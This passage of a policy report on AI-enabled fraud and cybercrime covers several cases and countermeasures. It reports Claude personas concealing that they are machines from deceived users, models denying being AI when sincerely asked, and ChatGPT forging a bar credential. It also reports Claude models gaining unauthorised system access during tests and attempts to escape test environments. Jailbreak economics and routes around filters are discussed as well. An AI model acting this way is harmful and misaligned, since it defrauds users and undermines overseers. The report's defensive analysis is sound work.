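This payment model helps explain why almost every exchange looked like ordinary role-play. In most scams, someone eventually asks the victim for money, and a model or monitor can recognise the request. This studio earned money from the conversation, so Claude never had to ask for any. The studio lied in its advertising and took payments through the app, so neither the lie nor the payments appeared in the messages Claude read and wrote. Its instructions to Claude resembled those of a legitimate companion app, where users know they are talking to a machine. Claude answered in character in effectively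 all the exchanges Anthropic sampled.

There were some warning signs. The studio told its personas never to reveal that they were automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. In a few of the sampled exchanges, including some where users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Developers should train models to act on such reasoning. Providers can also count these cases for each application. If they occurred in only one message in a thousand, this network would have produced more than 2,000 in two weeks.

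The studio used other companies' models for separate jobs. A small model suggested replies for the paid workers to send, scored how attractive faces were, and checked photos and voice recordings. An image-editing model made the profile pictures. Anthropic doesn't say why the studio divided the work, but the most likely reason is that each model was good or cheap enough for its task, which is how any software firm would choose. Dividing the work also meant that no provider saw the whole business. The image model's provider would have seen a customer making portraits, as many advertising agencies do.

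Anthropic gives no figure for what users spent. Many probably paid small sums and never learned that their matches were software, in which case they won't appear in the FBI's count either.

### Two scams run from Cambodia

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes two more conventional scams, both very likely based in Cambodia. The first targeted Indonesian men with paid social media ads for a fake dating agency. The ads led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to the messaging app Telegram. There, staff using ChatGPT persuaded them to complete a series of "tasks", each with a larger payment than the last. OpenAI thinks the group was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers' prompts suggest they were making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this.

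The scammers' administrative requests were far more incriminating than their flirtatious messages. They had ChatGPT write daily reports that listed each victim, the staff assigned to them, and a "kill" value, the target amount for the final demand. A few users identified themselves as scam workers, for example by giving their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice.

The second group ran at least six fake law firms that offered to recover money people had lost to earlier scams. It also impersonated real lawyers and IC3. The group told victims to pay fees before they could receive the money, which didn't exist. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that IC3 received more than 10,500 complaints about recovery scams in 2025, with losses of about $1.4 billion.

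The fake lawyers most often asked ChatGPT to translate messages, sometimes in a lawyer's style. A model has little reason to refuse to translate a polite letter about a refund. But ChatGPT also made them a fake membership card for the New York State Bar Association, and few people have an honest reason to request one. Models should refuse to forge credentials from real professional bodies, so refusals still have some use against fraud.

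### Controls for applications and personas

These cases suggest several controls that providers could add, though hardly any of them have been properly tested.

**Vet developers who run personas at scale.** Once an application has, say, a thousand users talking to AI characters, the provider should ask the developer for the app's name, who uses it and how it makes money, then open the app to check the answers. Comparing one of the dating apps with its Claude traffic would have shown that it promised real people but mostly supplied AI characters. There appears to be no published evidence on whether such vetting reduces fraud. The studio behind the apps would have tried to avoid vetting, since it bought access through resellers and spread its use over many throwaway organisations. The provider should therefore count users across all accounts that send similar developer instructions. Vetting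 would cause some delay for honest game studios, but it wouldn't affect a hobbyist with fifty users.

**Require personas to disclose that they are AI.** Gressel and colleagues instructed three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7) to pose as a person, then asked each one 100 times, in plain language, whether it was an AI. None ever disclosed that it was. A model should tell the truth to anyone who sincerely wants to know, whatever the developer's instructions. This is harder to apply in fiction, where a user may ask a character the same question as part of the story. If the application has told users from the start that its characters are AI, the model can safely stay in character.

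Researchers haven't shown that disclosure prevents losses. One volunteer in the week-long experiment did grow suspicious and ask whether they were talking to an AI, but accepted its denial, so an honest answer might have changed what happened next. However, a dishonest developer's software sits between the model and the user, and can delete an honest answer before the user reads it. So the provider should also investigate when an application tells its characters to deny being AI and its users keep asking whether they are real.

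**Review the whole application.** Gressel and colleagues ran three widely available content filters on 250 invented romance-baiting conversations that ended before any request for money. The filters examined one message at a time and correctly identified none of the scams. They flagged a few conversations, but only because they mistook harmless remarks for something like harassment. One filter, Meta's Llama Guard 3, caught 98% of fake tax demands and 76% of online shopping scams, so it could detect fraud when the messages contained threats or requests for money.

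The researchers recommend looking at how a conversation develops, for example whether quick intimacy leads to talk of investments, but they didn't test a monitor that does this. Such a monitor would probably catch the Indonesian scam, but it wouldn't have caught the dating apps, where nobody needed to mention money, or a group that hands its victims to a person before money comes up. To catch those, reviewers need the developer's instructions, the traffic from related accounts, the app's public description and any complaints from users.

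Reviewing whole applications is manageable because there are far fewer applications than messages. A person who spent ten seconds on each of the studio's 2.36 million messages would need more than three years of full-time work. The same person could review 20 apps in two weeks, spending half a day on each. Anthropic's discovery of the network shows that a provider can find this kind of fraud, but its account doesn't explain what led it to the studio. Providers could test application review by mixing records from fraudulent apps they have already banned with records from honest companion apps and checking whether reviewers can tell them apart.

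**Voice-cloning companies should require the speaker's consent.** A company can ask the speaker to read a random sentence aloud, then check that the voice matches the recording to be cloned. This would make it harder to clone a stranger's voice from a video on social media. People who have lost their voice and want to recreate it from recordings would need another way to prove who they are. In 2025, victims reported losing more than $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Criminals also use cloned voices to request company payments and promote fake investments. There seems to be no public evidence on whether consent checks reduce these scams. The effect may be modest, because criminals can switch to voice software they run themselves, but reading a sentence aloud takes an honest customer little effort.

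**Pass findings to companies that can act on them.** App stores need the names of apps and publishers, while banks and payment firms need the account numbers and cryptocurrency addresses that scammers paste into their chats. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Meta each shared information that helped with further investigations and bans. In one case, Meta's WhatsApp banned a scam's fake investment groups. The ban affected the scammers but didn't stop them. They told their targets that a competitor had falsely reported the groups.

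No AI company has published an estimate of the losses that its warnings prevented. The closest evidence comes from the FBI, which says that Operation Level Up, its program to find and warn people caught in cryptocurrency investment scams, has reduced potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024. That figure depends on guesses about how much more people would have paid, but preventing even a fraction of those losses would justify phoning the victims.

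### Asking a model whether a message is a scam

Models also help people avoid fraud. In a 2025 case study, OpenAI reported that people use ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, which it estimates is up to three times as often as others use it for scams. For every scam operation in the study, OpenAI also saw ChatGPT correctly identify the scam for people who asked about it.

The three-to-one ratio doesn't mean ChatGPT prevents three times as much fraud as it assists. One check protects one person, while a scammer can send a single AI-written text message to thousands of phones. OpenAI can count only the scams it recognises, and it might mistake a network like the dating apps for ordinary role-play. OpenAI gives no figure for how often ChatGPT's advice was right, or how many people kept their money because of it.

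In Heiding and colleagues' 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 97% of 363 phishing emails as suspicious and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 15%. The models in the study did better when asked directly whether an email was suspicious than when asked what its purpose was. Many people who paste in a message will only ask how to reply, so the model should look for signs of fraud without being asked.

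Romance scams are harder to check in this way. A friendly message gives the model as little evidence of fraud as it gave the filters, and someone who believes they are in love may never ask the model about it. If they do, the model should ask questions such as whether the two have met and whether the other person has mentioned investments. It can also warn anyone who has just lost money that fake lawyers may offer to get it back. Providers should test their models on whole conversations like these and publish how many scams the models miss, since a false reassurance could cost someone their savings.

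### What banks and platforms can do

A ban takes away one of a scammer's tools, but they keep their website, their bank accounts and their victims' phone numbers. Scam compounds were making plenty of money before they had ChatGPT. Other companies are better placed to stop most scams.

| Company | What it can see | What it can stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Messages, developer instructions, sometimes lists of victims | Use of its own model | Scammers can switch models or use more people |
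| Social media or advertising platform | Advertisements, fake profiles, who is paying | First contact with victims | Scammers move the conversation elsewhere |
| App store | The app, its publisher, complaints | New downloads | Developers can hide features from reviewers |
| Bank or cryptocurrency exchange | The payment, and often its destination | The loss itself | The victim approves the payment |

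OpenAI's cases support focusing more of the effort on platforms. OpenAI found that targeted advertisements seemed to drive much of the response to the fake dating agency. The scammers had to buy those advertisements, so the platform could have checked their identities before showing any to the public.

Banks get the last chance to prevent a loss, and they don't need to know whether AI was involved. One of the older volunteers who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's study, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but the bank declined the payment. That is only one case, but total reported losses also suggest that banks could prevent more harm than AI providers. If banks and exchanges prevented a tenth of the fraud losses reported to IC3, they would save victims about $1.8 billion a year, twice the losses in all the complaints that mention AI. Actual losses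 involving AI are probably higher, but AI providers can't expect to prevent all of them.

Banks can miss scams too. In 72% of investment scams reported to IC3, victims lost cryptocurrency, so a bank may see only a customer moving savings to a legitimate exchange. The exchange then has to notice that the money is going on to a scammer. For phishing at work, BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind the 7,700-person study, advises employers to assume that personalised phishing will get into some accounts, and to apply their existing containment measures more rigorously.

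Providers can offer early information that banks often lack. Before the final demand, the Indonesian scammers' daily reports named the victims and estimated how much more each could pay. A provider that finds such a list should treat it as an emergency and get the names to the police, or directly to the victims' banks where the law allows, while there is still money to protect. OpenAI doesn't say whether it did this. Sharing the names would probably have helped those victims more than banning the accounts did.

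## Check that the safeguards work and respond when they fail

A provider can learn how hard its safeguards are to defeat by having people try, though it can rarely tell how many scams or break-ins the safeguards prevented.

### From a claim to a release decision

To make a claim of safety against cybercrime testable, a provider should say which attacker it expects to stop, how much time and money that attacker has, and what the attacker must not be able to do. Anthropic did much of this for biological weapons. It assumed that attackers would need dozens of answers over weeks or months and would therefore want a universal jailbreak, meaning one that gets detailed answers to most questions in a field. The safeguards could therefore let through one bad answer without failing, as long as they prevented a universal jailbreak.

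Extortion needs a stricter claim, because an extortionist may get enough from one good session. A provider could write something like this (the numbers are invented):

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacker | One person who can program but has no security training |
| Budget | $5,000, four weeks and up to 20 accounts |
| What the safeguards must prevent | Using the public model to take customer records from a test company's network |
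| Comparison groups | Similar people using the same model without safeguards, and others using an open-weight model |
| Result that delays release | More than one person in 30 succeeds with the safeguards on |

Unlike real crime, this test has a control group, so it can measure how much the safeguards help. If 18 of 30 people succeed without safeguards and only one of 30 succeeds with them, the safeguards are preventing most of the successes. The group using an open-weight model shows what attackers could have done anyway. But the groups can't be too small. If none of ten people succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, and even with 30 people it could be nearly 10%.

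The provider should test each safeguard separately to learn what needs repair, then test them all together, because a disguised request that gets past one may also get past another. Suppose the model complies with 10 out of 100 disguised requests, and a classifier catches 80% of harmful answers. If their errors are independent, two harmful answers get through. If their errors overlap and the classifier catches only half of those ten answers, five get through.

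Companies have been reluctant to specify results that would stop a release. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared 12 companies' safety policies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They looked for if-then rules, which require a given level of protection at a given level of danger, and a pause if the company can't provide it. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is firmer on releases, although OpenAI still judges what level of risk is acceptable. If the remaining risk is above that level, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further safeguards reduce it.

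Failing the test doesn't have to mean a long delay. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a deliberately broad biology filter because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It then rewrote the filter's rules to allow more harmless work. A provider could also launch with a broad cyber filter and narrow it later, though the filter would block some honest users' work.

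### Who does the red-teaming

A provider's own staff can test every change the day they make it, but they may miss the same problems as the colleagues who built the safeguards. Outside testers help find those problems. Anthropic finds that public bug bounties produce many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding subtle weaknesses.

Government institutes add expertise in intelligence and national security. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute early versions of its classifiers. The testers could compare models with full safeguards, partial safeguards and none. They had documents on the safeguards' design and could see the classifiers' scores while testing. They found several weaknesses before and after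 release, one of them serious enough that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching that flaw alone.

Testers with this much help will find more flaws than most criminals would, but their results will make the safeguards look easier to defeat than they are. A provider should also hire a second team with only the access and information an ordinary customer has, and report the two teams' results separately.

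Automated agents can try far more attacks than people can, and repeat them after every update. The government testers built such a system, which turned a weaker jailbreak into a universal one. But a provider shouldn't rely on one agent, because it may keep trying the same sorts of attack. Reflection AI had this problem when it trained its probe only on conversations from its red-teaming agent.

Outside testers also need to know when to tell the provider what they find. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is a useful model. Transluce warns developers before it publishes security vulnerabilities, including universal jailbreaks and the most severe weaknesses in cyber safeguards.

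### How much effort it takes to get through

Criminals will weigh the time and money needed to defeat a safeguard against what they expect to steal. Public results for cyber safeguards seldom include those figures. OpenAI, for example, reports the share of harmful requests that its models refused in jailbreak tests. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, so an attacker would need about twelve independent attempts on average to get one harmful answer, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused 59%. This is a large improvement, but twelve attempts might take only a few minutes. OpenAI's monitors and account bans would stop some attackers, which is another reason to test the whole system.

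The AI Security Institute's Zero Energy results don't measure how well safeguards work, because the Institute ran the models with their safeguards off. Anthropic's account of its work with the two institutes lists what the testers found but not how long they took to find it. Anthropic's own red-teamers counted their attempts, but they were testing safeguards against weapons of mass destruction, not hacking.

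Even a good estimate of the effort needed to find a jailbreak would not account for resale. Suppose an expert spends 100 hours, at $100 an hour, finding a jailbreak that works on any hacking request. Most small-time criminals would be deterred by a $10,000 price, but if the expert sells the jailbreak to 200 of them, each has to pay only $50 to cover that. A provider should therefore also measure how long a jailbreak keeps working after its first use, because the expert won't find many buyers if the provider usually fixes jailbreaks within a day.

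Some attackers never have to defeat the safeguards at all, because they come in by a route where the safeguards aren't running.

### Eleven months without a filter

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed this kind of gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Anthropic's models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic said many vendors' checks were too weak to stop a would-be attacker.

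The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so no flagged exchange reached a reviewer.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had typed on the platforms. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found a handful of possibly dual-use conversations and no clear misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk.

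That is probably right, but it depends on whether Sonnet 5 caught the worst cases. Reading a random sample of the rest wouldn't show whether it did, because even if 3,000 exchanges in a row were harmless, there could still be more than 100,000 harmful ones among 133 million. It would be better to hide known harmful transcripts among the others and count how many Sonnet 5 finds.

Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that it had similar problems it didn't know about. Another incident supports this. In April 2026, an outsider told the company that a few contractors had obtained an API key and were using models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the unauthorized access had been possible for several weeks.

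Claude models also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Rep. Casar's office, which wrote to Anthropic about these incidents in September, said the earliest went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, so in both cases outside news prompted the search.

### Checks that would have revealed it

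The simplest check is for the provider to compare, each day and for every route to the model, the number of requests the model answered with the number the classifier scored. On the contractor platforms, the model answered an average of about 400,000 requests a day, and the classifier should have scored the same number. This check would have made a mismatch obvious on the first day.

The provider should also test every route, perhaps once an hour, by sending requests that the filter must block. Unlike a count, these tests show whether the filter still recognises harmful content and whether the block takes effect.

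A lack of alerts should set off an alarm. If the filter had flagged only one in 10,000 exchanges, the platforms would have produced about 40 alerts a day, so even one day with none would have been very suspicious. Red-teamers were also using these platforms to look for harmful content, which makes the lack of alerts even stranger.

Any setting that turns off a safeguard should have a named owner and an expiry date, and it should never also turn off the logs. With a 30-day expiry, someone would have had to renew this exemption about ten times.

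None of this helps with a route that nobody has listed. Anthropic's February risk report did not cover the contractor platforms at all. Staff will forget some routes, so the provider should draw up its list from the records of the servers that run the model.

The same checks work for cyber filters, where outsiders might be slower to hear of a failure. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report leaves cyber risks out of its main threat models.

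### When a safeguard fails

OpenAI's framework sets out a sensible order for responding to an incident. Reports may come from monitors, staff, users, regulators or the press. Staff judge how severe the incident is, contain it, investigate its cause and extent, and then make longer-term repairs. They also check whether the law requires them to report it.

If a provider learns that criminals are using a new jailbreak to break into companies, it should first stop the agents doing this and cancel the keys they use. It should also save the relevant records, since some will be close to their deletion date. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published after the incidents with its own models, describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Providers could use the same sequence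 for customers' agents, though the classifier would need a very low false positive rate.

Next, the provider has to decide whether to restrict the model. If it can't block the jailbreak quickly, it can apply a much broader cyber filter to everyone or send security questions to a weaker model. If that fails, it should withdraw the model until it has a fix. On-call staff need the authority to take these steps without waiting for an executive. Customers would lose an evening's work to a needless restriction, but a delay could do more harm, since one ShinyHunters affiliate took over a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Cloud partners need the same instructions, or the criminals will move to their platforms.

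The provider should notify victims as soon as it can identify them, even if it hasn't found the cause. The last step is the repair, which should include a search for earlier uses of the same flaw and a new routine test for it. The provider should then rerun the test of the whole system before lifting the restrictions.

### What companies have to report

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the New York law's terms. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but signing it is one way to show compliance with its AI Act.

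| Rules | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach involving the model, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

Most of the crimes that providers see would not trigger California's reporting duty. Harm from misuse generally counts only if it is catastrophic, which OpenAI's framework defines as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If all 17 organisations in the 2025 extortion case had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million. Investment scams cost Americans far more than $1 billion a year, but those losses are spread across thousands of separate frauds. October's $6 billion theft from Binance was large enough, but a report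 would be required only if a frontier model had contributed to it in the way the law describes.

The EU's rules could cover more, because they include serious harm to one person's health and to property. If criminals used a model to shut down a hospital's systems and a patient died, the provider would probably have to report it within ten days of learning that its model was involved, though it might never learn this. An ordinary romance scam probably wouldn't have to be reported.

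The filter lapse probably wouldn't have triggered these duties either, since Anthropic found no harm. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring companies to report any major safeguard that was off for more than, say, a week, so that regulators hear about gaps before someone exploits them.

Audits might also reveal such gaps. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Morrison Foerster, 2026). How much these audits reveal will depend on what the auditors check. Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, but it is unclear what counts as a violation. An auditor would have the same difficulty telling whether a company had broken a promise to act "as appropriate".

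### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outside assessors work inside their companies, on terms that vary considerably. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (a safety lab) and Goodfire (which studies models' internal workings).

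| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Company laptops, offices and tools, much like Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months | A handful of models, selected tests and records, for six weeks |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |
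| Other limits on publishing | Anthropic has no veto | Information from staff needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is not comparable to the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, and the complete findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

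In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise, which seems a fair assessment.

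Anthropic's terms are better, but they still leave outsiders with little evidence to examine. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shared its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could at least tell readers what kind of evidence was missing.

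Delaying publication briefly is easier to justify than redacting it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix the problems assessors find before they publish. This is reasonable for a working jailbreak, provided the delay has a fixed end.

The bigger limitation for cybercrime and fraud is that these assessments don't test whether an extortionist can get past the public safeguards. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on models' own behaviour during training and internal use, and METR's Anthropic report is about how much AI speeds up research.

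The same access would suit that work well. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only a finished model misses failures elsewhere in the company. The paper focuses on misconduct by models, but its argument applies equally to the filter lapse, which someone testing Claude's public apps would not have found. An assessor inside Anthropic could have asked for each platform's daily count of classifier scores and noticed that one was zero.

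## Prepare for criminals who use other models

A provider's safeguards, however good, apply only to its own models. If the provider blocks an extortionist, they can try one of its older models, go to a competitor, or download an open-weight model that nobody can take away. How much crime the safeguards prevent depends on how easily criminals can switch and how much worse the alternatives are.

### Where blocked users go

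The clearest case of switching models in Anthropic's September 2026 report involves virus research rather than hacking. In May, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models from countries where Anthropic offers no service. The scientists disliked Claude's refusals, so the platform's developer had the software send refused requests to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and later routed biology requests to more permissive models. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant harm.

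In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning bird flu experiments with Claude Sonnet 4 and then Haiku 4.5, both in Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic concludes that its classifiers forced the researcher to use these models. That may be right, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the researcher tried a stronger model first, and many people choose small models because they are cheap.

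None of the report's hacking cases shows a criminal switching models after a refusal, but the platform's approach would work just as well for hacking. A ban also does little once someone runs a model locally. In one of the report's cases, a consultant used Claude to build a phone-surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The finished system ran models on its own machines, so it kept running after Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant's work with Claude.

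### Why Anthropic found no hacking on Fable or Mythos

Anthropic credits the stronger safeguards on Fable and Mythos for this clean record, but several other explanations fit it too.

Criminals had little opportunity to use the two models during the period the report covers, December 2025 to August 2026. Mythos was never open to the public, and Fable 5 came out only in June. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, notes that Anthropic then disabled customers' access after the US government applied export controls. If Fable handled a fifth of Claude's traffic for a third of the reporting period, and attackers chose models the way other customers do, each case would have had about a 7% chance of involving Fable. There would then have been a roughly 50% chance that none of ten cases involved it.

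Criminals may also not have needed a better model. The ShinyHunters affiliate took over a company's cloud systems in three hours without Fable. But the criminal who tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model evidently wanted a better one.

Finally, the investigators may have missed some misuse, especially if criminals used stolen keys or divided up the work. This is less likely on Fable than on older models, because the 30-day retention rule covers it. But fraudulent users did gain access. The report mentions one distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model, presumably Fable, since Anthropic saw no such attempts on Mythos.

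The safeguards probably deterred some criminals, but the clean record is weak evidence of that. Anthropic could learn more by searching its logs for accounts that Fable blocked for hacking requests, then checking whether the same requests appeared on an older model. If hardly any accounts triggered a block, criminals mostly weren't trying. Anthropic could also test for missed misuse by having red-teamers stage attacks through Fable and counting how many the investigators notice.

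### Protecting older models

Pushing people onto a weaker model helps only if that model is too weak to do what they want. In the bird flu case, Anthropic judged that Claude's help was mostly clerical. For hacking, models below the top tier were good enough to steal data from thousands of organisations. A provider should therefore protect each model according to what it could help a criminal do, regardless of the model's age.

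The provider should run its current cyber classifiers on every model that can carry out an intrusion. Text classifiers are fairly easy to reuse, but each model needs its own probe. The provider should also carry warnings over from one model to another, so that a hacking request blocked on Fable gets a closer check if the same account sends it to Opus.

Retiring an old model has limited effect because people can switch to another one. When Anthropic retired Sonnet 4, the bird flu researcher moved to Haiku 4.5. Retirement also disrupts honest customers who have built products on the old model, so it makes sense mainly when the remaining models have better protection.

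### How far behind open-weight models are

*Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that open-weight models trail closed models by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Epoch AI scores models on an index of cyber ability. In October 2026, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and worked out when the best closed models had reached the same level.

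In July, the UK's AI Security Institute compared open-weight and frontier models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks, including one called The Last Ones. The Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

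| Test | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Institute, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Institute, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models at the time | 6–7 months |

The two estimates are fairly close, though the tests differ too much to show whether the gap grew between July and October. The Institute made little effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly overestimated their lag. It also warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

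Price won't deter criminals. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

### What a provider gains by restricting a closed model

A provider that restricts a closed model gives defenders time to prepare before criminals can get the same abilities elsewhere. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind closed ones, they will match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, around March or April 2027. A provider that acts alone may gain much less time, because a competitor can catch up sooner. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both jumped in ability in the same month, so restricting only one would have achieved little.

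Distillation could also shorten the lead. Anthropic's research found that a model trained on a frontier model's answers can gain dangerous hacking abilities even when few of those answers concern hacking. The original's safeguards don't carry over to the copy. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in stopping distillation, but stopping it would also preserve the time defenders have to prepare.

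That time is useful only if people fix flaws before it runs out. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to Moody's. At that speed, patching alone would take about half of a six-month lead.

### Project Glasswing and Daybreak

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The project started with about 50 partners (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). They included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and by May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws (Help Net Security, *Anthropic*). Anthropic committed more than $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations (longform.social). In October, it merged the project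 with its Cyber Verification Program (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI*).

OpenAI's *Security* news page lists a 10 August expansion of Daybreak, the company's own programme for vetted defenders, and a 3 September announcement for "frontline defenders", made the day Astra came out. But OpenAI doesn't appear to publish a running count of the flaws that Daybreak users find and fix. It should, because Anthropic's count has been very informative, though not always flattering.

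### 629 fixes or 217

Outsiders can measure only part of Glasswing. The public figures cover Anthropic's own search of open-source software, which it tracks on a public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). They leave out the flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly fix in their own software (Cornelißen, 2026).

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
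| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| The software's maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers replied | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, gives a lower figure for fixes, based on Anthropic's ledger, a public list of 7,349 individual findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) breaks these down into 217 marked fixed, 4,866 more reported to maintainers, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the ledger gained only 15 fixes in two months.

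Cornelißen explains that Anthropic counts 629 findings with a released fix, of which only 217 are marked "fixed" in the ledger. The ledger seems to lag behind the actual repairs. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, recorded 421 fixes on the dashboard in early September. That total has since risen by 208, while the ledger's has risen by 15. The higher figure is therefore the better estimate, but it is only one in eight of the flaws reported.

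The backlog of unfixed flaws is growing. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 fixes, according to dashboard figures quoted on a mailing list by Openwall (2026). The share fixed has since doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known fix has tripled to about 4,460. Maintainers released roughly 100 fixes a month in September and October. At that pace, they would need about three and a half years to clear the backlog, although some reports will turn out not to need a fix.

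VulnCheck also doubts that the flaws are much use to criminals. It traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them, compared with about six expected at the usual rate of 1.4%. The flaws may be less serious than Anthropic suggests, attackers may not have had time to use them, or maintainers may have fixed them in time, which is the purpose of the project.

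### Why repairs are slow

Models can search thousands of files for flaws, but people still do most of the work after that. In the process Anthropic described in May, its staff or an outside firm reproduces the flaw, reassesses its severity, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report. The maintainer, often a volunteer, then has to decide whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, write a fix and test that it doesn't break anything else. Users then have to install the fix.

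Poor reports slow this down further. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of them. If nine in ten reports look urgent, a maintainer can't tell which to read first. Of 34 published reports about curl, a widely used program for transferring data, its maintainers rejected 19 as not security flaws, rated six as low severity, and had not yet assessed the other nine.

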